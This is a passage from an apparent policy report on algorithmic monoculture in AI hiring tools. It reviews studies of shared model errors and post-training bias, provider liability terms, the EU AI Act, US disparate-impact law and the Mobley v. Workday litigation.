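The 10.6% represents 82 positions, which received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants, perhaps partly because a gap is easier to confirm where many people apply. If Black applicants for these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

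With hundreds of positions tested, some would fail by chance, and these counts already correct for that. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions show adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers think even this figure is too low, because about 62% of all applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, which left many positions with too few people to test. Nobody can check whether the gap is smaller or larger among people who did not report their race.

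The games contain no names, schools or addresses. Pymetrics also tries to remove group differences from all its models, but evidently did not succeed with all of them. The researchers could not see how the company developed its models, so they cannot tell whether it could have used a less discriminatory model for the same job.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the federal guidelines behind such tests, its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. The administration also wants to end the workforce demographic reports that tens of thousands of employers file each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).

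### Turned down for all ten positions

Only 522 people in the pymetrics data applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them (about 20 people) were recommended for none. Of the 35,712 who applied to four, 10% were recommended for none.

Chance would produce far fewer such cases. If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The study used a more realistic baseline, calculated from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was significantly above that too.

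Forty-two models served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. More often, different models used the same game data from an applicant. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once could carry those results through almost a year of applications.

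People who get a job early usually stop applying, so people who were repeatedly rejected may be overrepresented among those who reach ten applications. The study avoids this problem with a simulation, in which pymetrics ran the game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also drew smaller sets of models from jobs that had attracted some of the same applicants. An applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

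For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Systemic rejection in that experiment was about as common as chance would predict. They take this as a sign that the excess in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Ability alone can make rejections coincide. Imagine ten employers who share nothing and judge independently. Each rejects 70% of weaker applicants and 30% of stronger ones, and half of all applicants are weak. Each employer then rejects half of all applicants, so the expected rate of rejection by all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%. The actual rate is

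$$\frac{0.7^{10} + 0.3^{10}}{2} \approx 1.4\%,$$

which gives a homogenization ratio of about 14 without any monoculture. The pymetrics researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say how much of the 4% has this explanation.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Buying from another provider may not protect an employer from its competitors' errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so when two models were both wrong, they would have picked the same answer 33% of the time by chance. The actual models did so 60% of the time on average. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models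 gave the same wrong answer in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for company and architecture. A Google model and a Writer model with no known connection gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. Switching providers may therefore give an employer less independence than it expects.

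Kim and colleagues then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all used one model with one job description, the figure would be 75%, because every employer would interview the same quarter. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, which this part of the study didn't account for.

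### How post-training brings models into line

Providers' post-training seems to make language models agree more about applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open-weight models from different companies before and after post-training. Each model saw a vacancy and two short applicant profiles, and chose which person to interview. The researchers changed one profile's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and left the skills, degree and job title unchanged. They created 760 pairings across 76 occupations and showed each model every version 20 times.

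An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time, a slightly looser standard than rejection by all ten. Post-training raised the share of applicants excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. If the models chose by independent coin tosses, about 1% would be excluded, and if they always agreed, about half would be, since each choice is between two people and one always loses.

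Most of the increase came from agreement on qualifications. How well an applicant's skills, degree and job title matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after. The applicant's race, sex and age explained about 1.5% both before and after. Employers would presumably welcome this change, even though it leaves weaker applicants with fewer chances elsewhere.

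Post-training also increased age bias. Before post-training, the models were on average about 2 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant aged 45 to 58 than one aged 22 to 35. Post-training added another 3.6 points and shifted choices against older applicants in eight of the ten models. In Olmo, the only model family whose intermediate versions the researchers could examine, the penalty doubled from 5 to 10 points during training on written examples of good answers and barely changed afterwards. Age discrimination is also at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software.

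Among post-trained models, 20.1% of older applicants met the definition of exclusion, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Across all eight combinations of race, sex and age, the rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, up from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made the groups more unequal. The gap between the highest and lowest rates did grow in percentage points, but it narrowed in relative terms, with the highest rate falling from almost three times the lowest to less than twice.

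These rates depend heavily on the set-up. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion was below 1% in every group before post-training and between 47% and 55% afterwards. Post-training again raised exclusion, and older applicants again did worse. The experiments simulated hiring with brief profiles and used models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so it is uncertain how closely the results match what employers' systems do with full résumés.

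### How much agreement should one expect?

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the conclusion depends heavily on which one is used. Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. But if one of three wrong answers looks plausible and attracts 70% of mistakes, while the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models would agree on $0.7^2 + 2 \times 0.15^2$, or 53.5%, of their shared errors, which is not far below the 60% in Kim and colleagues' study.

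Jo and colleagues therefore allow questions to differ. They borrow a formula from educational testing, in which model $j$ handles item $i$ correctly with probability

$$\Phi(a_i \theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters for the item, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. Each item is one answer option, so the formula can account for a tempting wrong answer. When the researchers reanalysed the data from Kim and colleagues with this formula, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

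This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty of each item is estimated from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the formula will count the questions it affects as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with models that predict incomes. When they analysed only random forests, a family of similar models, the correlation between them seemed to disappear. It reappeared when they included other kinds of model, because these could answer some of the questions that all the random forests got wrong. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

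Jo and colleagues leave open whether the 71 models, most of them commercial, show monoculture. In the larger, more varied set, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who made the models than to what the models were good at. Jo and colleagues accept this as evidence of some monoculture.

In hiring, the equivalent of a hard question is an applicant who is hard for every model to judge, such as a skilled engineer with an unusual career. Her rejections are expected under a baseline that allows for difficulty, but she is still out of work. The baseline is useful mainly for deciding what would help her. A different model might identify her skills if the firms' models share a fault, but changing models won't do much if her application leaves out information any reader would need.

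### What monoculture costs, and whom

Monoculture looks better in a simulation by Kim and colleagues, which matched 60 applicants to 30 firms with one vacancy each. Half of the applicants go without a job whichever models the firms use, so monoculture affects who goes without a job but not how many people do. Applicants who found jobs liked them better when all firms used the same model, because a favoured applicant received several offers and could choose. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

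However, the averages for job quality leave out everyone who found no job. The simulation also covers only one round of hiring. If firms' errors are independent, an applicant who finds no job this year has a fresh chance next year, but if all firms keep using the same model, the same people may well be left without a job each time.

The loss to employers from monoculture has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extend the 2021 hiring model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that when no firm can gain by switching to another source, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.)

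The proof divides the candidates whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement into two groups. In the actual outcome, some have already gone to a firm that hired earlier, so their value is part of the actual total. The others were still available when the firm that would hire them under the best arrangement took its turn. That firm could have expected to get at least their value by switching to the source it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the actual total is at least the value of these candidates. At least one of the two groups makes up half or more of the best total, so the actual total is at least half of the best total.

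A guarantee of half is weak, but actual losses can be much smaller. In the example with three candidates, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use a human. The good candidate is then hired 85% of the time instead of 80%.

The result also requires that rankings put the better of any two candidates first at least as often as the worse one. If bias makes the wrong order up to $1/(1-\delta)$ times as likely as the right one, the best total can be as much as

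$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

times the actual one. For $\delta = 0.5$, where the wrong order can be twice as likely, that is a factor of five. With no limit on the bias, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. A strong enough penalty for age would break the original condition. And the total counts only what hires are worth to employers. If a shared algorithm happens to put one of two equally good candidates last, so that nobody hires her, employers lose nothing and the total doesn't change.

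Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and they doubt that it raises the risk of systemic exclusion. They accept that several algorithms provide more information than one, provided that the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. That condition did not hold in Kim and colleagues' simulation, where firms hired the best people when they all used the newest models. Those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but they were also more accurate.

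*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that for many tasks, several models are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Ordinary training often fails to produce this variety, so the paper aims to train models that are each accurate and rarely wrong about the same people. Suppose two versions of a hiring model each reject 10% of qualified applicants. If they reject the same people, one in ten qualified applicants has no chance at any firm using either version, whereas if they reject different people, every qualified applicant has a chance somewhere and each employer's error rate is unchanged. An employer would lose no accuracy by choosing a different version from its competitors, but it usually can't know which one they use.

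## Who pays for the errors under contracts and law

Suppose a provider sells access to a language model, and a software vendor uses it to build a tool that scores job applications. A retailer buys the tool. The model marks down applicants for career gaps, so the tool rejects a well-qualified woman who spent three years caring for a parent, and the retailer hires someone less able. She loses wages, and the retailer loses the extra value she would have brought.

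The retailer has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the provider, so each can look first at what its supplier promised. The applicant has no contract with any of them. Negligence law is unlikely to help her against the vendor or the provider, because American and British courts rarely award damages for carelessness that causes a stranger only financial loss, so she depends mainly on anti-discrimination law.

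### What providers promise their customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer the company's models and their outputs "as is", with no promise that the outputs are accurate, so a wrong answer is not in itself a breach of contract. The customer has to judge whether an output suits the intended use and whether a person should check it first. If Anthropic breaches the contract in some other way, the terms still exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and limit liability for any remaining losses to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits also apply to negligence, as far as the law allows.

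A liability cap based on fees does not vary with the loss an error causes. If two firms each pay $20,000 a year and liability is capped at one year's fees, a breach that causes a direct loss of $10,000 at one firm and $500,000 at the other leaves the first able to recover all of its loss and the second only 4%.

The main exception to the cap is the indemnity, a promise to cover the other side if a third party sues. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that the model's outputs or training data infringe intellectual property, and will pay any judgment. It makes no such promise about discrimination or bad advice. If the retailer used the model to write an advertisement and a novelist sued for copyright infringement, Anthropic would normally defend the retailer, but not against the rejected applicant's claim.

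The customer must also defend and indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to the data the customer submits, or to uses that break Anthropic's usage policy. A job application is data that the vendor submits, so if the applicant sued Anthropic directly, Anthropic might be able to make the vendor pay. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law, so the two companies could argue about which of them broke the law.

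OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also cover intellectual-property claims over outputs. The cover lapses if the customer modifies the output or combines it with another company's products, which many vendors routinely do. Features still in testing carry no indemnity. Customers who use OpenAI's financial tools remain responsible for their decisions, and users of Dots, the company's personal agents, are responsible for whatever the agents do and buy. If an agent orders 100 chairs instead of ten, the user has to dispute the charge with the bank or payment company.

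Firms that use open-weight models usually get even less protection. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B, the model in the calibration study described earlier, under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence lets a firm use, alter and sell the model, but gives no warranty or indemnity and excludes liability except where the law requires it or the parties agree otherwise in writing. A firm that offers its own customers a warranty does so at its own risk. If liability were capped at the fees paid, the firm would still recover nothing, because it paid no fees for the model.

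Anthropic's terms also send disputes to arbitration and bar customers from joining a class action. If one defect cost each of 1,000 small firms $2,000, none would have much reason to pursue the claim alone. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small firm generally has to accept the standard ones. The applicant isn't bound by these terms because she never agreed to them.

### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

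The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives each company in the chain duties to meet before anything goes wrong. It classes tools for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Unlike this report, the Act also calls the vendor a provider.

| Company in the example | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model, tell vendors what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data |
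| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manage risks, check the data for bias, test accuracy, make human oversight possible, and assess the system before selling it |
| Retailer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is in use |

Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

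The retailer takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or uses a general system for a high-risk purpose. A retailer that prompts a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore acquire the heaviest duties in the table without changing the model's weights. The chatbot's supplier must cooperate and share information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

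A separate test decides when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning almost never comes close to that. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so if the original model was trained on 10 trillion word fragments, a firm that retrains all its weights would reach the threshold at about 3.3 trillion. The 30,000 legal questions behind CoCounsel, at 1,000 fragments each, would total 30 million, or about 1/110,000 of the threshold. A firm that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own modification.

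The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification can change its errors. Nimble-9B's vendor used only 2,676 examples, and the result mislabelled far more neutral financial sentences than the original model had. The computing-power test sensibly keeps small firms out of rules written for companies that train large models, but it leaves documentation that describes a model that behaves differently from the one in use. The vendor's own duties should correct this for a high-risk tool, but there may be no such duties for a tool outside the high-risk categories, such as one that sorts financial news.

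The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027 at the latest.

The AI Act gives the applicant no right to compensation. She can complain to a national authority and ask the retailer to explain the part the system played in its decision, but any fine goes to the state. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Her best claim is probably against the retailer under equality law. If she presents facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the retailer has to prove that there was none, which would be hard without the vendor's records.

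### What the new product liability rules leave out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

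Under the directive, if a defective model is a component of a product, the model's provider can be liable alongside the company that made the product. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. No contract can exclude or cap an injured person's claim, so the terms described above would not protect a provider against it.

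However, the directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, lost data, and damage to property, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for professional purposes. According to the preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

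If a defect in an AI system that controls heaters burns down a family's house, the family can claim under the directive, but a grower who loses a commercial greenhouse to the same defect cannot claim for the building. The directive also does not cover an orchard's loss of its crop because of a defective frost forecast, or a job applicant's wrongful rejection by a defective tool. It is therefore strongest on injuries and household property, and covers almost none of the losses measured in earlier sections.

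Free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity is also exempt. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the whole product and can't use the directive to recover from the volunteers who wrote the defective part.

### How a disparate-impact claim works

American law gives the applicant a more direct route, at least if the tool's errors differ by sex, race, age or disability. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) in *Mobley v. Workday*, she must show a significant disparity that affects a protected group, identify the practice she is challenging, and show that this practice causes the disparity.

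Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the tool passes 500 of the women and 700 of the men. The impact ratio is 0.71, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. She identifies the tool's penalty for career gaps as the practice she is challenging. If the tool would pass 660 women without the penalty and still pass 700 men, she has strong evidence that the penalty causes most of the disparity.

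The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, for example because people with recent experience make fewer mistakes. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would have served the employer as well with less disparity, and that the employer refused to adopt it. A short skills test might qualify. An age case is easier for the employer to defend, since it needs to show only a reasonable factor other than age.

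A job applicant who wins a discrimination claim can get the job, back pay and an order to change the practice. Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, allows damages for distress and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. This limits the cost of unintentional discrimination to the employer and weakens its reason to pay for an audit.

The retailer may also struggle to recover any of this money from the vendor. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that Northwest Airlines could not make its unions contribute to the back pay it owed for sex discrimination, even though the unions had negotiated the wage agreements. The same reasoning would probably prevent an employer from using the discrimination statutes to recover money from a vendor, so the employer would need an indemnity in its contract.

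### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday instead of the employers he had applied to. Workday's personnel software collects and screens job applications on its customers' websites. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

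Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the federal statutes cover only employers and employment agencies. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated that function to it.

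Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The employers could still face a disparate-impact claim, but the vendor, the only company that meant to discriminate, would escape liability.

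Under the same order, a company that makes spreadsheet software is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the software to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A foundation model lies somewhere between the spreadsheet and Workday's tools. When a retailer uses a general model to choose between two applicants, the model takes part in the decision. But the model's provider never offered to screen applicants, may not know that the model is being used this way, and tells customers to check the outputs. A claim against a vendor that built a hiring tool on the model looks much stronger than one against the provider.

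Lin compared Mobley's record to that of 100 similar applicants who all fail at one employer, with Workday as the common factor. This matters for applicants whom many firms reject, because it lets a plaintiff add up rejections by employers that never coordinated. The statistical evidence is weak, since 100 rejections of one person could all come from a flaw in his résumé that has nothing to do with race, age or disability. But it was enough at this stage, where Mobley needed only a plausible allegation. The order dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

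In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes this as a low bar, which Mobley met by alleging that Workday had one policy of using its AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin rejected the argument that the tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Workday had told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its software in the relevant period, but that figure doesn't show how many its AI had scored. In July, Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported that the group could, for now, include people screened by HiredScore, a company Workday bought after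 Mobley sued.

The age claim is legally vulnerable because two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination statute. Lin disagrees with them. By April 2026, Workday and the plaintiffs were arguing over whether a higher court should settle the point immediately (Mealey's, *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal*, 2026).

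In June 2026 Lin let most of the latest version of the lawsuit against Workday proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state who sought jobs outside it, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools look only at qualifications.

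Workday made two filings on 10 November 2026, both quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In the first, Workday opposes class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argues that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if a customer switches them on. In the second, Workday asks the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of them.

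That last argument shows how hard it is for applicants to prove their case. An applicant sees only a rejection, while Workday and its customers hold the records of which features were on. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is a fair reason not to treat a rejection as proof of bias, but because most applications end in rejection or silence, it is little help in judging whether the features made the odds worse for older or Black applicants. A better test would compare each group's selection rates at the same employers before and after they switched the features on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it.

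Lin is due to hear that motion and the plaintiffs' request for class actions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. Whether the applicants can sue together matters a lot because each claim is small. If 50 equally good people compete for a job that pays $50,000 a year, wrongly excluding one of them costs that person $1,000 of first-year pay on average. Few lawyers would take a single claim of that size against a company with Workday's resources.

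### Federal agencies retreat and some states advance

Government agencies can investigate before a victim discovers how a model treated her, but several American agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact. In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, its rule on lending discrimination. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, lists three changes. The rule no longer bans lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. It also narrows the definition of discouraging people from applying for credit, and it prohibits some programmes meant to help disadvantaged groups borrow.

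The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued the CFPB over these changes on 29 October 2026. Rouzer's account is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

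These changes matter more in lending than in hiring. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can withdraw its guidelines without ending the right to sue. The lending statute has no equally clear provision, and it protects lenders that follow the CFPB's rules in good faith. If a borrower sued a bank whose model rejects Black borrowers more often, the bank could rely on the new rule as a defense, unless a court strikes the rule down. An employer could therefore be liable for a disparity produced by a shared model even if a bank using the same model, with the same disparity, is not.

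Some states are moving the other way. California's legislature passed a bill to step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). Since October 2025, the state's employment regulations have also treated a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, including when it uses an automated system. This rule is close to Lin's reading of federal law, and it would still apply in California if a higher court overturned her ruling.

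Colorado tried to divide responsibility between the developers and users of high-risk AI systems. Its law, as passed in 2024, required both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce it, so a rejected applicant could not have sued for damages under it. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

### Should the provider or the firm pay?

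The usual economic argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When the error is in the shared model itself, that is often the provider. Suppose the provider could remove a model's penalty for career gaps for $1 million, while 1,000 employers would otherwise each spend $10,000 finding and correcting it. Having the provider fix it would save $9 million. The provider can also see patterns across customers that no single customer can. It is also more likely to have the money to pay, whereas a small vendor may go bankrupt after losing one large case.

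Other errors depend on what the firm does. The retailer chooses the cut-off score, decides whether a person reviews the rejections, and knows what the job requires. If the provider had to pay for every bad hiring decision, the retailer would have less reason to take care. Workday similarly argues in its defence that customers configure the tools and make the decisions. This argument is persuasive where recruiters actually review the applications, but much less so when a rejection arrives within an hour in the middle of the night. Even then, a customer's own fixed rule, such as a required licence, could have caused the rejection.

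Making the provider liable for firms' financial losses has another drawback, because those losses are uneven. Suppose 100 firms use a model, and its errors cost 99 of them $100 a year each and the other one $100,000. A provider that had to cover all these losses and charged every firm the same would raise its price by $1,099 a year. The 99 firms would pay about 11 times what the cover was worth to them, and many would leave. The provider could charge the high-loss firm more, but only if it knew what errors cost each customer, which is information the Equitable Objective also requires. Free models such as ECMWF's would be even harder to sustain, because ECMWF has no price to raise.

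This is a good argument against compensating firms for lost profits, but a weaker one against compensating applicants for harm. A firm can choose another model, have a person review the model's output or buy insurance. An applicant can do none of these, and usually doesn't know which model was used to assess her. If the law let her claim against both the vendor and the employer, she at least wouldn't lose because each blamed the other. The two companies could then divide the damages in their contract. Small employers would often pay most of the damages, since the vendor generally writes the contract, but both companies would have a reason to look for errors beforehand.

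### Losses that nobody has to cover

Even if courts accept Lin's reading everywhere, the firms and people who suffer the losses will still have to bear many of them. The retailer that hires a worse candidate because of an inaccurate score loses money, and its suppliers' standard terms exclude that loss. The orchard that relies on a free forecast doesn't have even a capped claim, because it bought nothing from the forecaster. Firms that know about these risks can build them into their prices, but a farmer who sows because of a text message is much less able to do so.

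Some federal discrimination laws don't cover applicants to small employers. Title VII and the disability statute cover employers with at least 15 employees, and the age statute covers those with at least 20. An applicant rejected by a shop with ten employees therefore has no claim under these statutes, although the shop may use the same tool as a national chain. Small firms are also the least able to fine-tune or audit the model, so their applicants may face larger errors.

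Other applicants are rejected for reasons that discrimination law doesn't cover. If the tool had marked down career changers, and they were equally common among men and women and in every race and age group, each group would have the same selection rate. Five employers could use the tool, reject the same career changers and each have an impact ratio of 1. Lin's reasoning would let a rejected applicant sue the tool's vendor over all five rejections together, but the applicant would still have to connect them to a protected characteristic, which isn't possible here.

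## Rules and institutions for a model that many firms share

A career changer wrongly rejected by five employers that use the same model may have no legal claim, but the model's provider could still correct the error. The provider would need a reason to care about such applicants and a way to find out about them. Some proposals would give affected people a say in how the provider trains the model. Others would have governments regulate the provider like a water company or build their own model.

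### Who sets the objective

The provider usually decides alone what the model should do well. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers might notice some harms earlier if their teams included more people from affected groups, and that users' feedback should influence the model's design. For climate information, Mozaffari and colleagues propose "co-production", in which scientists, forecasting services and Indigenous communities develop the information together.

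A provider could put this into practice with a council of firms and affected people that chooses between candidate models. But a simple vote would not protect a minority. In the monsoon example, 900 coastal villages want a forecast of 1 June and 100 inland villages want 11 June. The coastal villages would win the vote, and the forecast would be ten days wrong inland. Training on squared error gave 2 June, so a vote would leave the inland farmers slightly worse off. The council could instead agree on a maximum error for any village before it considers any model. If the limit were five days, only 6 June would meet it.

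Filling the seats is also difficult. A provider can easily find its largest customers, but the people whose applications will be rejected next year don't yet know it. Small firms can rarely spare someone to attend meetings, so the council could end up representing the firms that already adapt the model best.

Another option is to write the priorities into the model's objective. Mozaffari and colleagues suggest fairness-aware loss functions and error measures weighted by population, so that a mistake over a city counts for more than one over a remote ocean. But population is an imperfect guide to need. A city of 10 million would get 200 times the weight of a farming district of 50,000, although a wrong forecast may harm each farmer more than each city resident. Weighting training by population could also make forecasts on land worse, because much of the weather that reaches land forms over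 the sea. It is safer to use population weights only to score finished models.

### What the provider reports

If a provider publishes only one average error, a firm learns little about what to expect for its own customers. The provider could instead publish errors by group, place and type of use. Bommasani and colleagues call for documenting both the biases in the shared model and the harms that appear once firms have adapted it. They suggest combining user studies from many applications, which no single firm could do.

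For weather forecasts, reporting by type of use is fairly easy. The provider can calculate how much its past forecasts would have saved users with thresholds of 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3, and a raisin grower can look up the savings for the threshold closest to its own. Users don't have to disclose what errors cost them.

Reporting accuracy by category is harder for language models because they have many uses. A provider that reports accuracy for every combination of five groups, 20 regions and ten uses has 1,000 figures to estimate. If accuracy is around 90%, estimating each figure to within two percentage points takes about 860 labelled cases, or 860,000 in all. Even if the model were equally accurate for every combination, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50. A provider could reasonably publish results for broader categories and examine a narrower one when there is some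 sign of a problem.

The figures would still describe the shared model, but a fine-tuned system can behave quite differently. Firms would also have to report their own results, and many would hesitate to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. They might be more willing to send results to an independent body that published only combined figures.

### How a complaint could reach the provider

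Complaints are one such sign of trouble. If 1,000 employers each receive two complaints a year about career gaps, none is likely to notice a pattern, but a provider that received all 2,000 would. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues found no mechanism for passing complaints from the people harmed to the provider. They argued that redress requires both feedback and accountability to reach the provider.

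Parts of such a channel now exist in Europe. Under the AI Act, a rejected applicant can complain to a national authority, and a vendor can complain to the EU's AI Office that a model's provider has broken the Act. Neither route is designed for reporting an ordinary error to the company that could fix it. Copyright holders have a more direct route through the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed in 2025. The code commits providers to set up a contact point for copyright complaints. In the contracts, the provider similarly covers customers against copyright claims but not discrimination claims.

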